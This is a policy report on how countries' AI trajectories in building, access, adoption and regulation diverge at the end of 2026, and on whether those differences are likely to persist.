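# Planning for AI transitions that unfold differently across countries at the same time

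## One AI transition or many at once

Countries build, buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence in very different ways at the same time. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the government of the United States, whose companies make most of the strongest models, was focused on staying ahead. President Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" and set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead and manage the risks. In November he went to China to discuss the subject with Xi Jinping (Munga 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*).

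The European Commission asked two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more information about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, gained its powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

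For developers in Uganda and Kenya, the pressing question was which model to download. Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that handles several languages, runs on Qwen 3, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For newer work, its developer used Google's Gemma. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train, need less computing power to run, fit on a phone and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where fewer people read. In Kenya, the start-up founder Michael Michie said that most of his clients choose Chinese models, partly because the country has few AI chips. His account comes from *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026), published by Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an interest in the story, but Munga also finds many African developers turning to Chinese models. She adds that they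 are choosing the products rather than China itself, and would switch to a better one.

All these places are going through the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over a growing share of the work that economies and governments depend on, and institutions change in response. They differ in their trajectory, meaning how they build, access, adopt and regulate AI over time. A country can do a lot of one of these and almost none of another. Kenya, for example, adopts and adapts models but builds no frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Building one takes a vast amount of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and few countries have enough.

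OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their main models closed, running them on their own servers and charging customers for access. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. The difference matters for safety because a company can add a filter to a closed model or cut off a user anywhere in the world, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

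In this report, a jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce rules there, such as a country, a US state or the EU. A safeguard is any rule, test, technical limit or institution meant to reduce harm from AI. Examples include the Commission's letters to OpenAI and training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

### Planning as if there were one future

Much thinking about AI strategy starts from a story about how events will go. Single-scenario planning means choosing a strategy on the assumptions that AI will develop in one particular way and that it will develop the same way in every country. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, warns against "banking on a single predicted future", arguing that neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have a good record in this field. That warning addresses the first assumption. The second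 gets less attention, and some of the best-known scenarios show why it is easy to miss.

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, starts six months behind. By August 2027 the gap is two months, and DeepCent has about a tenth of the world's compute while American companies together have 70%. Other countries play minor roles. Britain's AI safety institute was promised early access to new models, but the promise covers only models that OpenBrain releases, so the institute sees nothing. Close allies eventually get limited access to a siloed system. When a whistleblower reveals how far things have gone, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel,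 Russia and China join in. The story assumes that two countries decide the outcome and that the rest can only object. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* similarly describes the other governments as discovering a race that they have no means of stopping.

*AI 2027* is a scenario rather than a plan. It describes itself as "one of many possible futures", has two endings, and came with a promise of prizes for rival scenarios. By the forecasters' own account, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later. Problems arise when others treat its storyline as the future to prepare for. A Kenyan or Dutch official who did so would find almost no decisions in it that were theirs to make.

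Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays by a former OpenAI researcher, assumes a simpler world of two camps, the free world and the authoritarian powers, with China as the main rival. One chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essays against events two years later and concluded that the forecasts all converge on one decisive event.

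A third well-known scenario, which involves no race, is the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. People lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, until the loss is irreversible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts assume a fairly uniform rollout with a "global and permanent" result, whereas he expects institutions to push countries onto different paths. If competition drives the process, it could still reach every country eventually, on different dates and by different routes, and a government would want to know which route its country was on.

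Writing more scenarios does not by itself remove the assumption of a single transition. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios and ten endings, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. In one of the gradual scenarios, a research collective breaks the protections on a powerful open-weight model, uncensored versions spread online, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass harmonised laws against publishing models above a certain scale. A planner who worries about countries acting differently would want to ask what happens if only two of the three pass the law.

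Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, go further by including one country's choices among their variables. They ask whether progress will accelerate or plateau, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, which they offer for testing strategies against different futures. But each world still has one answer to each question for all countries, while in the same year copying a breakthrough may be easy for a Chinese laboratory with thousands of chips and infeasible for a company in Nairobi.

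### What makes a transition a patchwork

A patchwork transition is a period in which countries or regions follow clearly different AI trajectories at the same time. The term is a working label without a settled literature. The definition requires clear differences because no two countries are identical.

Country A's position at date *t*, written *x*<sub>A</sub>(*t*), has four parts: what it builds, what it can access, how far it has adopted AI and how it regulates. Country B trails A if *x*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) = *x*<sub>A</sub>(*t* − *τ*), where *τ* is a fixed delay. B follows the same path at its own pace if *x*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) = *x*<sub>A</sub>(*f*(*t*)) for some increasing function *f*, which stretches or compresses the timeline. The transition is a patchwork when no shift or stretch of the timeline makes the two histories match, even roughly. For example, a country that spreads downloaded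 models through its clinics and schools without ever training a large one is in a position the United States has never been in.

"Roughly" still calls for judgement. A practical test is whether a safeguard that works in one country would fail, or have nothing to act on, in the other. The Commission can ask OpenAI what its agents did because OpenAI runs the models and can check. If a Kenyan firm retrains Qwen and runs it on its own machines, Alibaba has no such records to hand over. By that test, the EU and Kenya are already on different trajectories in at least one respect.

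People easily confuse a patchwork, in which AI transitions differ across countries, with a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power. Five countries that each train frontier models, deploy them in their armies and keep the details secret would make a multipolar world but not a patchwork, because they would share one trajectory. Conversely, a patchwork can exist when one country holds nearly all the power, if some of the others buy its systems, some ban them and some build on free substitutes.

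The speed of an AI transition is different from how much it varies across countries. *AI 2027* says its progression from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats humans at everything could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than written. At a fifth of the speed, the scenario would take years longer but would still be about two countries. A slow transition gives countries more time to drift apart, so slowness and unevenness may well occur together, but a fast transition can be just as uneven if only a few countries have the compute to take part. Convergence Analysis's survey of scenario methods shows that planners already treat speed and the number of actors as separate variables. Whether those variables take the same value in every country is another question.

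Regulatory fragmentation is the closest existing concept, but it covers only differences in law. Jedlička contrasts the EU's strict AI legislation and China's binding rules with the largely voluntary American approach, and such contrasts dominate the policy debate. But law is only one of the four parts of a trajectory. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which covers use of Anthropic's own models, puts usage in Singapore at 4.6 times what its population would predict and in Canada at 2.9 times. Across countries, usage rises strongly with income. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, users in low-adoption countries more often hand over a whole task, while those in high-adoption countries tend to work through it with the model. One company's customers are an imperfect sample, particularly where developers prefer Chinese models. Still, no law caused Kenya's chip shortage, and harmonising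 laws would not end it.

### Hard cases

If one country follows another's path exactly, but two years late, this is not a patchwork by the calendar test, and the follower can predict its future from the leader's past. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China similarly trails the United States by three months. Both governments create special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and AI advisers in both capitals make the same argument for rearmament. Jedlička rightly counts the scenario as a partial picture of development at several speeds, but the American and Chinese paths in it hardly differ.

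In practice, one country is unlikely to follow another's path with an exact lag. A country whose laws and skills in 2028 match those of the United States in 2026 will still have the models of 2028, by subscription or download. The United States never had to absorb models two years ahead of its own laws and skills, so a country that lags in these but not in access to models is on a different trajectory.

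If the world splits into two internally uniform blocs that differ in what they build, permit and use, it is a patchwork of two parts. This is easier to manage than most patchworks because there is only one border to watch and two parties to any agreement. If the blocs differ only in whose side they are on, the world is bipolar but going through a single AI transition. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario from Marine Corps University, describes an "AI Cold War" between the free world and authoritarian regimes. It seems closer to the second case, since its mixture of prosperity and war preparation sounds much the same on either side.

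Countries within a bloc are unlikely to all approach AI the same way. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares national strategy documents with those of three regional bodies. EU member states share the Commission's ambition to lead the world in AI, but they write about human rights and national security more often than the Commission does, and some go further than it does on entrepreneurship. Strategy documents are weak evidence of what governments do, but these suggest that treating "Europe" as a single actor is a simplification, even though the EU is the one bloc with a common AI law.

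The hardest case to classify is a country that pulls far ahead of all the others. The argument for planning around a single scenario is strongest here, because if the leader's systems soon determine every country's security and prosperity, only one trajectory matters and planning for the rest is wasted effort. But as long as the other countries still have real choices about which systems to admit, how to use them and how to defend themselves, there are several transitions, however unequal.

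In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". If defences elsewhere improve too, a large lead need not determine the outcome for every country. How large a lead would have to be to do so is an open question, and reasonable planners will disagree about it.

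Those who expect others to keep some room to act have to work out what a government, a developer or a safety organisation can do that will still reduce harm when its neighbours have taken a different path. Stories that describe a single future leave out this practical problem.

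## How countries' AI paths differ at the end of 2026

The evidence on the four parts of a trajectory is uneven. Compute is the easiest to measure because chips pass through customs and appear in company accounts. The adoption figures below rest mostly on one company's data. Comparing access requires piecing together export rules and news reports, and comparing rules requires reading the laws and checking which parts already apply.

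### Building models and owning compute

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published estimates of national shares in its *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

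For May 2025, Epoch AI used a different method. It added up the performance of known chip clusters and put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The change in method alone could explain why China's figure is lower in 2026, so the two figures are poor evidence that its share fell. Both methods put the United States ahead of China by a similar margin. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only small shares in the 2025 estimate.

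Training is even more concentrated. The commentator Dror Poleg charted data up to August 2026 from Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. When a model is associated with several countries, he splits its compute equally among them. The database will miss obscure models, but those are unlikely to use much compute.

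China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts all mainland Chinese buyers as a single group and leaves out smuggled chips. In a separate report, Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China.

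Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If that total and Epoch's refer to about the same date, China has about 12% of the world's compute. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could put China's share anywhere from 9% to 17%. Even at 17%, the United States would have about four times as much compute as China.

Chinese chip-making does not yet solve the problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

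These figures mostly cover where the chips are, not who owns them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips are in data centres outside the United States, so a country can host a lot of compute while its government has little control over what runs on it.

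*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) traces the same split across the whole industry. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies hold and which take place on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link amounts to government control. Still, the two governments have different options, since Switzerland can set rules for head offices and Vietnam can inspect factories.

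The pair also compared these positions with governments' AI strategies, which tend to name finished products such as language models, along with investment sums, and to leave out materials, chip packaging and networking hardware. A country may therefore hold a useful position in the supply chain that its strategy does not mention.

The United States also depends on other countries. According to Stanford HAI, it hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

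### Who can use the strongest models

A country that trains no frontier model can still buy access to one if the seller and the seller's government allow it. According to *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (July 2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, the US government directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its advanced models on national security grounds. The think tank gives no date for the order and cites no document, so this is thin evidence of how far the order reached or how long it lasted. Its second example is Ukraine, which it says briefly lost the Starlink satellite internet service in 2022 and 2023 on the whim of the owner, Elon Musk.

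An order of that kind cannot affect a copy of Qwen that a developer in Uganda has already downloaded. Governments that depend on foreign AI therefore face a trade-off between the strongest closed models, which may be better but to which access can be revoked, and open-weight models, which may be weaker but will stay available. A hospital system that needs to work every day for ten years could reasonably prefer an open-weight model.

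Running any model also takes chips, and the United States has been tightening its chip export rules. In November 2026 it moved to close a loophole that Chinese firms had been using, so Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand now face stricter limits on advanced AI chips, according to *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. All four countries stand to lose some access because of what Chinese companies did. Besides smuggling, another problem for Washington is that Chinese customers can rent computing power in data centres outside China, which Epoch AI described as generally legal under US export controls, subject to end-use and sanctions-list checks.

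The Policy Center for the New South doubts that many countries can build their own chips, data centres and models. It recommends what it calls the "Singapore" approach, in which a government keeps control of standards, data and strategic direction, imports the hardware and software, and deals with several companies to avoid depending on one. Having several suppliers protects a country against one company's decision, but helps much less if all of them are American and Washington gives them the same order. Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but expose the country to a second government, and the think tank points out that China could use the spread of Huawei's equipment for espionage and economic pressure.

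### How widely people use AI

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which covers 147 economies. Microsoft starts from anonymised usage data on its own products and adjusts for the devices people own, the market share of operating systems, internet access and population.

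The newest figures are Microsoft's for the second quarter of 2026, reported by the news sites RYT9 (2026) in Thailand and IT之家 in China (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). Worldwide, 18.8% of working-age people used generative AI, one percentage point more than in the first quarter. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 40.6%, and Japan rose from 22.5% to 24.7%. Thailand reached 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, although most of the products Microsoft counts are American.

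Both sites repeat Microsoft's finding that the gap between the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South is growing. Microsoft (2026) had said the same about 2025, when adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast in percentage points. The earlier and later figures together give a slightly different picture:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
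|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in points has grown by more than a quarter in about a year. The ratio has hardly changed, because use in the South is growing almost as fast proportionally as use in the North. If both groups kept growing at these rates, the gap in points would keep widening until the North ran out of new users. Whether the trend is good or bad news for a poorer country therefore depends a little on whether one looks at the gap or the ratio. The comparison is approximate because the periods differ in length.

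The averages for the North and South hide a lot of variation between countries. Misra and colleagues find the same link with income as in Anthropic's figures, but some rich countries are well above or well below the level their income would suggest. The United States is only a few points above the average for the North, and Thailand is below the average for the South.

The measure has two weaknesses for comparing countries' trajectories. First, coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes, which makes estimates there more uncertain. China is the second-largest builder of AI, so the best adoption data are weak for one of the two countries that matter most on the other measures. Second, the measure doesn't capture how much people use AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts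 the same as an engineer who delegates a day's work to an agent every morning. Microsoft says that no single metric is perfect and that it is still refining this one.

A country with 30% adoption could depend on AI more heavily than a country with 50% if its users had built AI into banking or power supply. To judge how exposed it is, a government would need to find out which systems would stop working if the models did, which a count of users doesn't show.

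### What the rules require

AI laws differ across countries in what they cover and how much is already binding. The table mostly follows the comparison of the EU, the United States and China in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026), published in Singapore's *Straits Times*. The Chinese dates are those of the laws themselves, and the EU date for general-purpose models is when the AI Office gained its powers.

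| Jurisdiction | What is binding | Since when | On whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: bans on some uses, transparency duties, rules for general-purpose models | In force 2024; enforcement on general-purpose models from August 2026; high-risk duties from late 2027 | Those who develop, distribute, deploy or use AI systems in the EU | AI Office, European Data Protection Supervisor, national authorities |
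| China | Cybersecurity Law, measures on generative AI, rules on labelling and AI companions | Cybersecurity Law 2017; generative AI measures 2023 | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China, with the police ministry and the market regulator |
| United States | No comprehensive federal AI law; general federal law and some state laws apply | No single date | Depends on the agency and the state | Federal Trade Commission, Department of Justice, state authorities |
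| Singapore | Rules for particular sectors; the general AI frameworks are voluntary | No single date | Companies in those sectors | Sector regulators |

The EU has the broadest AI law, but one of its largest parts has not yet taken effect. The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It sets no specific rules for spam filters, requires chatbot companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, and bans systems that manipulate people. High-risk systems, the category just below banned ones, include safety features in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications. The EU has deferred the duties for these systems to late 2027. From then on, sellers will have to provide activity logs so that results can be traced, and meet high standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Until then, a French company can buy a tool that ranks applicants even if the seller doesn't meet those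 requirements.

China has no single AI law, but it already has many binding rules on AI. Companies must register a service with the authorities before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They must also obtain training data legally, get consent before training on personal information, label what their models generate, and block prohibited content, which includes fraud, violence and anything the state considers a danger to its interests. Makers of AI companions must interrupt users with breaks, remind them that the bot is not a person, verify ages, limit the time minors spend, and prevent virtual intimate relationships with minors. The same regulator handles the rules that protect users and the rules that protect the government from them.

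United States policy is moving towards less AI regulation by the states, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law. Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024, covering high-risk systems, then replaced it with a narrower one that avoids mentioning discrimination. Chee reports that observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and to an executive order threatening to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House has also published a nonbinding framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop state laws from hampering innovation. Members of Congress have proposed a "kill switch" law that would require companies to be able to shut down dangerous AI tools.

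A company launching a general chatbot with a few million users would face different rules in the EU, China, the United States and Singapore. In the EU, it would have to make clear that users are talking to a machine and label generated content. In China, it would probably have to register first, and it would have to keep certain political topics out of the answers. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though some states, including California and New York, have transparency rules. Singapore's general frameworks are voluntary, but the company would have to check whether any sector's rules applied. It could build a separate version for each place or try to build one that meets all the rules, which China's content rules make difficult.

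Smaller countries have to decide where to stand among these paths. The Policy Center for the New South sees signs of fragmentation where it had hoped for convergence, and warns of conflicts where a product that is legal at home breaks the rules abroad. Many governments respond by adopting voluntary standards, such as the OECD's AI principles, which keep them compatible with everyone but don't require anyone to comply.

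### Different rankings on each measure

The United States and France show how little the four measures move together.

The United States has 72% of the world's compute, while France was marginal in Epoch's 2025 ranking of clusters. The United States also has an advantage in access, because American companies make the strongest closed models and any order to exclude foreign nationals would exclude the French. France leads on adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts it at 47.8% in the first quarter of 2026, well above the 33.0% the United States reached a quarter later. France also has the more comprehensive law, since the AI Act applies there and the United States has no national equivalent.

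A country's position on one measure is a poor guide to its position on the next. People do not always use AI more where the law gives them reason to trust it. Nearly two-thirds of Singapore's working-age people use generative AI under largely voluntary frameworks. Light regulation does not reliably lead to more use either, since France has stricter rules than the United States and uses AI more. Income explains more, but the United States is also richer per person than France. With so few countries, none of these comparisons can establish a cause.

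The mismatch between where AI models are made and where they are used affects who bears the risk from a faulty one. Singapore trains almost none of the world's frontier models, yet a larger share of its population uses AI than in the United States, where most of them are made. If a popular American model began giving bad medical advice after an update, a larger share of Singaporeans than Americans could be asking it for advice, and the people able to fix it would be in California.

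## Whether the differences will last

The differences between countries at the end of 2026 could be temporary. Some countries had electricity long before others, and today all developed countries have it. If AI spreads the same way, a government could treat the differences as delays and plan for the situation countries will eventually share.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects countries' paths to diverge and the differences to last. He reasons that institutions shape how a society takes up a technology, that early choices are hard to undo, and that publics and governments understand AI differently and react accordingly. He calls his historical comparisons heuristic, meaning that they illustrate recurring patterns but don't predict what AI will do. The evidence for his premises varies in quality.

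### The case for lasting divergence

The claim about institutions has the best support. Jedlička argues that the American AI industry grew out of conditions that are hard to copy, including strong financial institutions and an entrepreneurial climate, while the EU and China have largely incompatible institutions with their own histories. He thinks the EU's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses, and that the Communist Party's control of China's economy lets it manage deployment more tightly.

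Survey data confirm that the country a person works in matters for whether they use AI on the job. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Under 3% of workers in Bosnia and Herzegovina used generative AI at work, against about a quarter in Luxembourg. Part of that gap comes from the jobs people do, since a country with more programmers will have more AI users. But country still predicted who used AI after Henseke controlled for occupation, industry, education, workplace size and several other factors. In Romania and Portugal, even workers whose jobs suited the technology rarely used it.

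Workers in jobs suited to generative AI used it mainly in countries where more people already worked at a computer most of the day. The correlation across countries was 0.88. Among countries with similar computer use, the link between suitable jobs and use was stronger where more workers received training. These are correlations from a time when only 12% of the workers surveyed used generative AI, so they can't show that training causes uptake. They do suggest that how a country fared in one wave of technology affects how it fares in the next, as Jedlička's argument requires.

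*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption was substantially higher in the United States than in Europe. This is consistent with France's lead in Microsoft's figures, because the study surveys workers and firms while Microsoft counts all users, and because adoption varies widely within Europe. The study attributes an important share of the gap to differences in the workforce and the mix of firms. Adoption is also associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. Some of these causes will last longer than others, since an employer can start encouraging staff next month, but a country's mix of firms may take decades to change.

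Jedlička relies mostly on history to argue that early choices are hard to reverse. A choice is locked in when routines, past spending and the need to fit in with others make it hard to change, even if something better exists. His example is railway gauges. An 1846 British law settled a dispute over track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. The example is odd because lock-in left both countries with the same gauge. Lock-in preserves whatever wins early, so it will preserve differences between countries only if they choose differently at the start and lose little by being incompatible.

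His examples from AI fit better. Developers' early decisions about training data and behaviour may leave "foundational imprints" on later models, and he cites tests in which some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in keeping with Chinese content rules. So far, countries that use the models seem able to switch between them easily. For example, the developer of Uganda's Sunflower moved from Qwen to Gemma for newer work. Data centres, laws and long procurement contracts are probably harder to change, though this is inferred from how they usually work.

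The claim that societies will react differently has the weakest support. Jedlička starts from the sociological point that people act on their interpretation of a situation. If enough customers believe a healthy bank is about to fail, their withdrawals will make it fail. People also organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811–12 and the Swing rioters against threshing machines in the 1830s. He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. His argument shows that people resist new technology, but not that they resist it more in one country than another, and both groups of machine-breakers were English.

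Jedlička uses this argument against scenarios of gradual disempowerment. He examines the one by Kulveit and colleagues, as well as a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. The only feedback loops in either scenario make things worse. People mostly look on, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent any revolution. Jedlička objects that strikes, protests and new laws also feed back into how AI spreads, and that their effects will differ under different institutions.

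Disempowerment would be global only if resistance failed in every country that matters, and a scenario that assumes a uniform rollout leaves unexplained how that would happen. Jedlička's objection does not show that resistance would succeed anywhere. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he does not work out under what conditions each of his mechanisms would be decisive. A government that held AI back might protect its citizens' influence for five years or for fifty, and his account gives no way to tell which.

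### The same models in every country

However, companies in two countries do nearly all the frontier training, so a bank in Lagos and a bank in Lisbon choose from much the same short list of models. When a better model comes out, both can usually get it the same week, which was never true of power stations or railways. This is a good reason to expect similar capability in most places, as long as the sellers' governments allow the sale.

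Countries with access to similar AI capability can still use it differently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracked the spread of Chinese open models, which are free to download, in China and the United States. Chinese and American developers adopted the models at similar rates just after a release, but adoption then kept growing in China and levelled off sooner in the United States. Scientists in both countries used the models widely, but the models were selectively absent from the commercial settings that the study examined. Some companies may have used the models without disclosing it because of political exposure.

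*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares 141 countries and finds that their economies are unevenly exposed to frontier AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) studies how use varies with a country's income and language, and notes that it may matter a great deal whether people use AI for work and schooling or for leisure. Two countries with the same share of users could therefore diverge economically.

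Countries that share an AI supplier can end up with some of the same rules. A Kenyan company that downloads a Chinese model gets a model that refuses to answer some political questions, unless the company retrains it. Companies may also apply one large market's rules everywhere because a single product is cheaper. But each country still decides whether a court may use AI in sentencing and who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice.

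### How quickly open weights spread capability

Open-weight models strengthen the case for convergence because no seller can withdraw them. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

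The lag is longer in hacking skills, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private-test figure may be more accurate.

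Capability also gets cheaper to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Together, these lags mean that almost every country has access to a rising minimum level of capability, including the capability to do harm. Countries still differ in their access to frontier models, the number of copies they can run, and the skill of the people running them.

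A lag that stays the same in months can become a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can handle. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If it doubled every month, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. Mozilla also finds that the length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

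All of this depends on companies choosing to publish model weights and governments letting them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights for six weeks in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and Ergo became the best open model left, the lag on Raschka's measure would nearly double.

### One country outgrowing the rest

A much more drastic convergence would occur if one country pulled so far ahead that the others' choices stopped mattering. The research organisation Forethought examines whether this could happen through economic growth alone, without a war, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which it calls speculative.

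Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If they all grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, and an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could break this pattern. A country could spend its output on more machine workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In Forethought's model, an economy that starts at size *Y*<sub>0</sub> has reached this size by time *t*:

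*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

The constant *k* is the same for every country, and an economy's growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by about 13%, and the ratio between them has risen from 8 to 71.

The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can hold only until output reaches physical limits. Forethought's argument requires output to double at least every couple of years. Forethought thinks doubling within weeks is plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also makes very fast growth conditional on overcoming physical resource constraints.

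Trade is the simplest reason to doubt that the differences will last. Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so if the United States went it alone with 25% of world output, the other 75% could outgrow it. To avoid this, a country would need more than half of world output before going it alone. Forethought considers this possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison presumably uses the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

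No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require steps that only a few foreign companies can perform, and rebuilding those steps at home would be slow and expensive. Forethought replies that a leading country might separate its economy from others even if output temporarily fell threefold, provided it expected output to double every year afterwards. It might also separate gradually to avoid the fall.

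The differences might not last because other countries could copy the leader, which is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology invented elsewhere. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American model might direct workers in a German plant to build new robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chips.

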